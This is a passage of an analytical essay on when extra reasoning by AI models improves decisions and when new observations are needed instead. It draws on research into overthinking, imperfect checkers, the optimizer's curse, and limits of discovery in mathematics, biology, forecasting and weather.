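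The other paper, *Thinking Past the Answer*, reports much larger losses. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images as well as text. They cut each chain of thought at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They called reasoning past the first right answer "verbose" overthinking if the model kept that answer, since this only wastes tokens, and "harmful" if the model finished with a wrong one. Stopping each chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and by as much as 21.

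Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that no model could follow that rule, because it requires knowing the right answer. The rule also counts lucky guesses as successes. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by guessing at random, independently at each of ten checks. It has a 94% chance of being right at least once, but only a 25% chance at the final check. Under the rule, this difference would count as a 69-point gain from better stopping, although no usable stopping rule could improve the model's accuracy.

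Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a right answer on 24% of open questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. If guessing explained these losses, they should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be right. This suggests that many of the early right answers were more than luck, but it doesn't show how many of them a model could have recognised as right at the time.

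### Comparing the answer now with the answer later

A model deciding whether to stop has to compare two probabilities. One is the chance that the answer it would give now is right, and the other is the chance that the answer it will finish with is right. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, call these the commitment and the verdict. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then:

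value of continuing = verdict − commitment − expected cost of the remaining reasoning

This is the value of computation for a model that will continue reasoning as usual if it doesn't stop now. The model needs both probabilities to decide whether to stop. Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. In the first, the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right, so the model should stop. In the second, that chance is only 25%, so the model should continue if the extra reasoning reduces its utility by less than 0.25.

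Many methods for controlling reasoning use a second program that predicts only whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin show that tracking this forecast over time doesn't help, because nobody can know beforehand which way a sound forecast will move, whether the reasoning is helping or hurting. The forecast can stay at 50% while the model's chance of being right if it answered immediately falls from 75% to 50%.

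Zhou, Rong and Lin directly compared stopping with continuing by interrupting a 1.5-billion-parameter model every 512 tokens as it worked on mathematics problems and asking for its current answer. They ran four new continuations from each of the 379 points where a chain of reasoning had first reached a right answer. The continuations ended with the right answer 3.6 percentage points less often than stopping would have. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of these points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

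Even this small figure covers only cases where the model's answer was already right, so more reasoning could not help. When it is unknown whether the answer is right, the value of continuing also depends on the chance that the answer is wrong and more reasoning would correct it.

In a further test, the researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 such points, giving some other number as the answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 94% of the time, almost as often as without the false correction, so stopping as soon as the current answer looked doubtful would have been the worst choice.

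Accuracy can fall with longer reasoning even if no answer gets worse. Suppose four reasoning chains are running, each on a different problem, and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%, only because the easier problems are gone. The same selection effect makes it look as if professional chess players do worse by thinking longer.

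Zhou, Rong and Lin separated the two effects by following the same chains over time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the average dropped by 16.8 points because the other chains had finished and were no longer counted. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 20.0 points and the drop was 24.4. Across the six models they tested, wherever accuracy fell, it fell because of the change in which chains were still running.

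This explains some of the earlier evidence for overthinking but not all of it. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also checked their result on chains that ran long without forcing, and accuracy fell from 54.2% to 47.3% as length increased. Selection alone would produce such a decline. It doesn't affect their main curve, which includes all 60 problems at every budget, but accuracy there falls by the equivalent of only half a problem.

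Perfect stopping would have improved accuracy only slightly in the models that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested. A hypothetical rule that uses the correct answers to stop each chain at its best checkpoint raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the larger one, or two extra correct chains in each case. It also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the usable stopping rules they tried both improved accuracy and saved tokens.

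All six models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), and most tests stopped at 4,096 tokens. Leading models are much larger and often reason for far longer. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* finds that overthinking depends more on the model than on the question, so a limit of about two points may not hold for other models. The HealthBench results show that leading models also sometimes abandon good answers.

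### Many attempts and imperfect checkers

A model can also use extra computation by starting again from the beginning. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one right answer, and ten thousand make it almost certain. But the model still has to pick out the right answer, and taking the most common one often fails when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many that the model solved, but only rarely.

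The formula gives the true success rate only if a perfect checker is available. A program that verifies formal proofs comes close. Most checkers sometimes pass wrong answers, as a set of software tests does when it misses a bug. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then the chance that an accepted answer is right is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If p and f are both 0.001, a million attempts will produce about 1,000 right answers, all of which pass, and 999 wrong answers that pass. An accepted answer is therefore right about half the time, however many attempts the model makes.

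*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the overall chance of success as the chance that the checker accepts something, multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is right. With p and f at 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success with the imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |
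| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

This limits how much a mind that works by trial and error can gain from speed. A mind that becomes a million times faster can make a billion attempts in the time it once needed for a thousand. With a perfect checker, it could then solve problems on which each attempt has only a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But if the checker passes one wrong answer in a thousand, an accepted answer to such a problem would be right only about one time in a million, so the checker has to improve almost as much as the speed does.

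A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the check's pass rate for right answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and become about even after the answer passes one check. Passing another independent check of the same quality would raise them to about 1,000 to 1. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks by the same verifier are not independent. For example, a set of tests that misses a bug will miss it every time the tests are run.

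Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming exercises. They used each exercise's standard tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see whether the accepted programs worked. One program, meant to pick out the positive numbers from a list, passed the standard tests, which used only whole numbers, but wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers.

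Weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the checker. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time. Those models are now old, but the limit comes from the formula and applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. This happens because the tasks differ in difficulty. A program that passes on the first attempt is probably a correct solution to an easy task, while one that passes only after a hundred failures was probably written for a hard task and is more likely to be a wrong program that the checker accepted.

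Extra thinking seems to make the decision worse here, even without counting the time and compute it uses, because the rule of submitting the first program that passes ignores how many failed before it. Good's theorem rules this out for an ideal reasoner. A reasoner that remembered the failures could lower its confidence in the passing program and submit nothing.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best-looking of many options causes a similar problem, even if the estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so the winner's estimate is usually too high. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the idea to Harrison and March, who called it post-decision surprise in 1984, and to Smith and Winkler, who called it the optimizer's curse in 2006.

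*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error in the highest of K estimates. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the options, and κ the expected value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The option with the highest estimate appears to be better than the average option by σκ but is really better by only h²σκ, so its estimate is too high by (1 − h²)σκ.

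Suppose a mind is comparing plans whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and its estimates have errors of the same size. Half the variance in the estimates is then real. The best-looking plan compares with the average plan as follows:

| Plans compared | How much better it looks | How much better it is | How much better the best plan would be with exact estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
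| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Considering more plans still improves the mind's choice here, but it also makes the mind overrate that choice more. The mind will give up a reliable plan worth 3 for the best-looking of a thousand new ones, which seems worth 4.6 but is really worth 2.3. It can avoid this mistake by halving each new plan's estimated advantage over the average before comparing the plans.

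In the table, the best of a thousand plans is worth 3.2 when estimates are exact, almost as much as the best-looking of a million plans when estimates are rough. A fast mind with time to spare may therefore do better to examine a small number of plans carefully than to generate many more, provided that thinking can improve its estimates.

Less reliable estimates are more likely to rank highest by mistake, so they need a larger correction. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recommends such a pessimistic rule for language models that choose the highest-scoring of many answers.

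The error can be worse still for an AI that tests changes to itself and keeps those that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a harmful change tested by a measurement whose typical error is as large as the harm. If the change makes the AI 1 point worse, it will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases it will seem to improve the AI by about half a point on average.

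### Whether models can judge the value of their own thinking

These errors matter most if a model can't tell when further thinking is worthwhile. One approach is to train it with a reward based on the value of computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, scored each chain of thought as:

(log probability of the right answer with the chain) − (log probability without it) − (penalty for the chain's length)

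The model generated four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers trained it on the chains that scored above the average for that question, then repeated the process. A logarithmic score rewards any information about the right answer, even if it doesn't change the model's answer, so the score is slightly different from a measure of how much the decision improves.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with the new reward reached 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens per answer, while a standard method that rewards only right answers reached 61.9% with 215 tokens. Across the models and comparisons, the new reward cut the number of tokens by 23% to 45% without reducing accuracy. The models also learned to write shorter chains of reasoning for easy questions, which shows that training can teach a model to adjust its thinking to the problem. These were 2024 models, and their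 chains were very short by current standards.

A newer method trains only the decision to stop. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, recorded a model's reasoning, asked for its answer at many points, and found where the answer stopped changing. They then trained the model to keep reasoning until that point and then stop. The training did not require an answer key, because they compared the model's answers only with each other.

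On a standard set of mathematics problems, better stopping cut a 4-billion-parameter model's token use by 40%, while its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens saved slightly less and reduced accuracy to 87.7%. Stopping earlier was possible because, in 88% of its reasoning chains, the original model reached a correct answer that it never changed, typically about a fifth of the way through. As Zhou, Rong and Lin's results would suggest, better stopping didn't make the answers more accurate.

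Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models already have much of the information they need to decide when to stop. They had a 7-billion-parameter model explore several chains of reasoning at once and keep those to which it gave the highest average probability. On 100 problems, the chains it kept were about a quarter shorter than ordinary ones and were right 92% of the time instead of 84%. Exploring several chains takes extra computation, however, so the shorter chains did not by themselves mean less computation overall. The researchers then trained models on such chains so that the models would produce them directly.

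In all of these tests, the model worked on one problem at a time. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a token budget shared across each exam. In one version, they labelled each question with a random value between 1 and 15 points. As with Dean and Boddy's conveyor-belt robot, the best policy is to work wherever a little more thinking would add the most to the total score.

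None of the seven models did anything like this. They mostly took the questions in the order given and used much of the budget on the early ones. The correlation between a question's value and the effort a model put into it was 0.00 in the 5-question exams, 0.04 with 10 questions and 0.11 with 20. The correlation with position was much stronger, reaching −0.48 in the longest exams, where later questions received far less effort. In the 10-question exams with random values, the models used about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had failed to solve even with a large budget for that question alone.

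Asking the models to plan how to spend the budget made them attempt more questions, but it didn't make them favour the valuable ones. The two strongest models still started with the hardest questions when those came first and were worth the least, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easiest and most valuable questions came first. In the 20-question exams, all seven models would have scored higher if they had solved each question separately with an equal share of the budget.

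Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, looked for the step at which such judgements fail. A model saw a series of labelled examples that mostly fitted a simple rule. The model could pay to consider a richer set of rules, which might predict the remaining examples better. Paying was worthwhile only if the improvement lasted for enough future predictions to cover the price. Except at the lowest prices, the richer rule became the more probable explanation long before it was worth paying for.

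When language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters saw only the examples, the price and the number of rounds left, they made the same decision every time, even though their predictions had often begun to move towards the richer rule. When told the expected gain per round, three models weighed it correctly against the price and the remaining rounds, but only if they could reason before deciding. Only one model finished its reasoning without being told the gain, and it failed to estimate the gain itself. Much smaller networks, trained on this task alone and rewarded only for the final result, learned when the extra computation was worth its price.

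## Which problems yield to thought alone, and which need observation

Most of the language models in these tests had only the question and their training to work with. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2008 that a machine in that position could not cure cancer or ageing, however fast it thought. He wrote his Technium essay *Thinkism* in reply to forecasts in which a superhuman AI designs new proteins within hours, orders them by email and has working nanotechnology two days later.

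### Kelly's argument and the replies to it

Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His case against it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data.
2. The missing data have to come from new experiments.
3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up because the experimenter thinks faster.
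4. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to test the simulation against real cells, at the pace of real cells.
5. The world will therefore often set the pace of discovery, and a superhuman AI will produce no instant cures.

Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly. His argument is hard to dispute where the data are too limited, but he gives no evidence of how much could be learned from existing data. He also says little about how many experiments a better thinker would need. If each experiment takes a year, needing three rather than three hundred could bring a cure much sooner.

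*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that people often have everything they need for a discovery centuries before they make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old and were widespread by 1280, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. These are good examples of neglected opportunities but weaker evidence for thought alone, because a balloon has to fly before anyone can be sure of the design, and the microscope mattered because of what people saw through it.

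The reply also describes a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. Picking one face out of 4,000 familiar ones takes only 12 bits, and the respondents already knew what Napoleon looked like. Choosing among known possibilities takes much less evidence than discovering what the possibilities are.

Biology now offers better evidence that existing data contain more than researchers have extracted. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of known proteins. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), they can predict how a mutation will affect a protein without any training on mutation experiments, and their predictions correlate with laboratory measurements. Researchers used another model, Geneformer, to simulate deleting genes and identify possible drug targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle,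 and later experiments supported those targets. It still took experiments to show that the predictions were right.

*Think Twice* agrees with Kelly that simulation models need physical tests. But once researchers have tested part of a model, they can reuse it, as engineers do when they design a bridge by calculation. A five-year study might confirm that a simulation of a disease is accurate, and the simulation could then screen a million treatments in an afternoon. The top-ranked treatment would still need its own trial because of the optimizer's curse.

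Researchers can also experiment faster, use less material, run many experiments at once, or choose better ones. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Running tests in parallel helps most when each test is short. Giving a drug to a thousand mice provides much more information than giving it to one, but it still takes a year to learn the drug's effects after a year.

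### How much a few observations can reveal

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, stars brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that forms a picture. The picture contains 4,194,304 bits and takes seven weeks to arrive. The next one comes ten years later. People use the time between pictures to work out the physics of the universe the pictures come from, and eventually they outwit the senders, who think far more slowly.

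Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that there is a limit. Each new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so it takes at least twenty bits to pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. But he objects to the assumption that this limit must be close to what people already achieve. Four million bits would be enough to choose among an enormous number of theories, if every bit were relevant and none repeated another.

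The story also shows that thinking can leave a question undecided. After years of work on the first picture, two theories survive. One says the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other says it encodes a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, settle the matter. The story is fiction, but it is realistic in that people use thought to produce the theories and an observation to choose between them.

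titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, argues that the falling-apple claim is wrong or at least misleading. The first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot, including that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. But by then most of what a video of an apple can show is already clear, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

The video also lacks the facts that matter for gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a smaller distance because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram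 ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

The superintelligence could explain the fall by mass only by supposing that an object trillions of trillions of times heavier than anything in view lay just out of sight. Simpler explanations are that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The pictures in titotal's article were generated by software that included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that inferred either theory from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

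titotal is right about what a mind could reasonably believe after three frames. Yudkowsky's words claim less than that, and a mind with enough time could certainly list general relativity among a great many other theories. The list would be useful mainly as a guide to what to observe next. Someone who already had Einstein's theory in mind would know to check the orbit of Mercury, which departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

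### A test for which limit binds

We can often find out whether a decision suffers more from too little thinking or from too little evidence. Let V(C, E) be the expected value of the decision after an amount of computation C on evidence E. Hold the evidence fixed and double the computation, then go back and add evidence while holding the computation fixed:

- gain from thinking = V(2C, E) − V(C, E)
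- gain from observing = V(C, E + new evidence) − V(C, E)

In the two-option example, a reasoner that has run 100 simulations gains only 0.0006 from running another 100. It would gain 0.126, about 200 times as much, from learning the uncertain option's actual outcome. At that point, the reasoner should stop simulating and look for a way to observe that outcome.

| More computation, same evidence | More evidence, same computation | What limits the decision |
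|---|---|---|
| Helps | Doesn't help | Computation |
| Doesn't help | Helps | Evidence, unless a better method would help too |
| Helps | Helps | Both, so compare what each gain costs |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | The method, a need for both at once, or nothing, because the decision is already as good as it can be |

A code-breaker, for example, may need both a longer message and more time, and gain nothing from either alone. A plateau can also come from the method, as Kim and colleagues found with their training recipes, so anyone applying the test should try several ways of using the extra computation before deciding that the evidence is the problem.

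*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model, trained only on text written before 1931, that could help apply the test to scientific discovery. Researchers could give it more and more time on a question that later experiments answered, then repeat this with the experimental results included. If it succeeded without the results, the answer was already within reach in 1930, but failure would prove little because leading models reason much better than one of this size.

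### Mathematics

A proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already have, so someone who can't find one needs more computation, not more observations. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, is an example. Computers had confirmed it in trillions of instances without proving it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

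The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

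AI systems have needed very different amounts of thinking for different problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which took a single prompt. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

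Mathematicians can also check an answer by computation alone. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models discovery as a loop in which an AI generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and learns from them. As the AI exhausts the easy discoveries, true results become rarer among its candidates, so a growing share of what an imperfect checker accepts is false, a problem that proof checkers largely avoid.

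In their model, if discoveries become rarer according to a power law with exponent α, finding D of them takes work proportional to D<sup>α</sup>, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, a mind that does a million times as much work makes a thousand times as many discoveries. A fast mind can do all this extra work in mathematics, but if each check is a laboratory experiment, the laboratory has to become faster too.

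### Proteins and patients

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts mathematics and physics, where researchers can often judge ideas without a physical test, with biology, which depends on experiments that take time and money.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins designed to attach to five target proteins. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 worked from the targets' three-dimensional structures, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The same report lists 322 designs tested, of which 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. Results varied widely between targets. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes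 for one target and only one for another.

The models had already selected these 322 as promising, but about nine in ten still failed. More thinking might have raised the success rate. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reached 19% in its original paper, although on a different set of targets.

OpenAI's models did much better when they started from more evidence. In a second round of tests, they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached to their target. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but an existing antibody already provides a structure that works.

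Suppose a laboratory wants a 95% chance of finding at least one protein that attaches, and each design succeeds or fails independently. It must test 26 designs if 10.9% work, 15 if 19% work, and only 3 if 70% work. Better thinking therefore saves a lot of laboratory work, but it may save little time, because a laboratory can test 26 designs in parallel almost as quickly as three.

A protein that attaches to its target is also far from being a medicine. Researchers still have to test whether it attaches to anything else, whether it is stable, what it does in the body and whether it is safe, according to oaoage. Developing a drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average, according to OpenAI.

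Trials in people take up much of that time. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take three to four years if things go well. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would have to wait at least three million subjective years for the result. Adding patients would make the result more precise, but a one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that takes two years to appear, however many patients it has.

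Thinking can still save years here by improving the choice of drugs to test. Suppose each trial takes four years and a company tests one drug at a time. If one drug in ten works, the company will need 40 years on average to find one that does. If better analysis of existing data raises the share that work to one in two, the average falls to eight years.

### Forecasting

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster reasoned badly or because the evidence didn't settle the question. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, separates the two. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the available evidence supports a probability of p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

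p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the evidence supports a probability of 70%, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% or 80% expects 0.22. Better thinking can remove the extra 0.01, but only new evidence can reduce the 0.21.

Those two forecasters are tied, but neither has reached the limit. Both could improve without new evidence by averaging their forecasts, which would give 70% and a score of 0.21. Likewise, a tie between people and machines does not show that either has reached the limit.

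*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports such a tie on Metaculus, a forecasting site with a different scoring system. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. These figures imply a margin of error of about six points per question in either direction, so one team may really be several points better than the other.

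In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals were 20 points ahead of the AI systems on the same questions, so the systems were well below the limit at that time. The systems' progress since then shows that the limit is at least about as high as the professionals' performance, but not that the professionals have reached it.

There are signs that forecasters haven't yet learned all they can from the available evidence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one company founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Market prices combine many people's judgements, so large and repeated profits suggest that the prices didn't reflect all the available evidence, though the most successful founders may also have been the luckiest. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that language models are still improving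 dramatically with more computation, but that includes the computation used to train them.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an AI forecaster a fixed collection of news articles and varying how long it can think about them. They could then keep the thinking time fixed and add another week of news.

### Weather

Suppose that small errors in measuring the weather, a chaotic system, double every two days. If meteorologists made their measurements ten times more precise, the errors would need log<sub>2</sub>10, or 3.3, more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast would stay useful for another 6.6 days. Measurements a million times more precise would add 40 days.

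More computation on the old measurements can't be assumed to do the same. Suppose the traveller from the first example has a perfect model of the weather, unlimited computation and a notebook with one reading for every past day. Each reading is equally precise and has its own independent error. After one day of growth, an error is √2 times as large, which halves the weight that the reading should have in the best estimate of today's weather. With today's reading counting as 1, the whole notebook is worth:

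1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

All the past readings together reduce the error only as much as a second reading today would, by a factor of √2, which extends the forecast by one day. More frequent readings would increase this gain, and forecasts of a real atmosphere have many kinds of error that grow at different rates. Computation can help more when the model is imperfect, as all real models are.

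Real forecasts gain less from better measurements than this calculation suggests. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) used high-resolution models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* and found that forecasts of day-to-day weather were useful for about ten days. Reducing the initial errors tenfold extended this by up to five days. Very small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in precision adds less time than the last. If each tenfold improvement added half as many days as the one before, starting from five, even perfect measurements would add no more than ten days.

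In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the usual estimate that weather can be predicted at most two weeks ahead. They adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, for forecasts throughout 2020. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days and were still useful after 30.

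But they chose the adjustments by working backwards from the weather that followed, which no forecaster can know in advance. Their result suggests that better knowledge of the starting conditions could extend forecasts well beyond two weeks, but not that computation could supply that knowledge. When they used the same starting conditions in a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, so some of the adjustments compensated for flaws in GraphCast itself.

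### Choosing what to observe

So far we have assumed that the evidence stays fixed while the mind thinks. In practice, a mind can also use its time to decide what to observe next. Suppose one of 1,000 chemical compounds kills a dangerous bacterium, and a laboratory has ten days to find out which one. Each day it can prepare one dish containing any number of the compounds, and it sees the result the next morning.

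Suppose the mind uses its time to refine the present decision. It studies the chemistry and narrows the candidates to 100 equally likely compounds. If it had to choose immediately, its chance of being right would be 1%, up from 0.1%. If the laboratory then tested one of them each day, the chance would reach 11% by the deadline.

If the mind plans the tests instead, it can do far better without knowing any chemistry. It puts half of the compounds in the first dish. If the bacteria die, the right compound is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. Each day it splits the remaining candidates the same way. Ten results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so the laboratory is certain to find the compound in time.

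A laboratory that can prepare many dishes at once can finish even sooner. The mind gives every compound a different ten-digit label made of zeros and ones. The first dish contains all the compounds whose first digit is 1, the second contains those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The next morning, the ten results give the ten digits of the right compound's label.

| Plan | Dishes | Days |
|---|---|---|
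| One compound at a time | About 500 on average | About 500 on average |
| Half of the remaining candidates each day | 10 | 10 |
| Every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten labelled mixtures, all at once | 10 | 1 |

A human chemist could find the last plan in an afternoon, so it doesn't take a very fast mind. A good plan can save a lot, but only up to a point. Each dish gives a yes or a no, so no plan can guarantee identifying one compound in 1,000 with fewer than ten dishes, and even the best plan takes a day. In real tests, compounds can interfere with each other and results can be wrong, so a laboratory would need to repeat some of the tests.

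Chemical knowledge also helps when combined with planning. If the mind used it to narrow the candidates to 100 and then halved them each day, it would finish in seven days instead of ten. The same knowledge added less than a percentage point to the chance that an immediate guess would be right.

When a project needs several rounds of experiments, with each round depending on the results of the one before, its length is:

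number of rounds × (thinking time per round ÷ speed of the mind + time the world takes to answer)

A faster mind directly shortens only the thinking time. It can also reduce the number of rounds by planning better experiments, and it can prepare for every likely result while it waits. Suppose a project takes 100 rounds, each with a week of thinking at human speed. The table compares a human-speed mind, a mind a million times faster, and a fast mind whose better plans need only 10 rounds.

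| Time the world takes to answer | Human speed, 100 rounds | Million times faster, 100 rounds | Million times faster, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.9 years | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One day | 2.2 years | 100 days | 10 days |
| One year | 102 years | 100 years | 10 years |

If an answer takes a minute, as it might when a computer checks a proof, the fast mind finishes about 10,000 times faster, even if its plans are no better. If an answer takes a day, the fast mind finishes eight times faster.

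Automated laboratories can move some problems up this table. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one, where the model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. This reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. But automation can't make patients respond faster, so when each answer takes a year, thinking a million times faster saves two years out of 102, while needing a tenth as many rounds of experiments saves 92.
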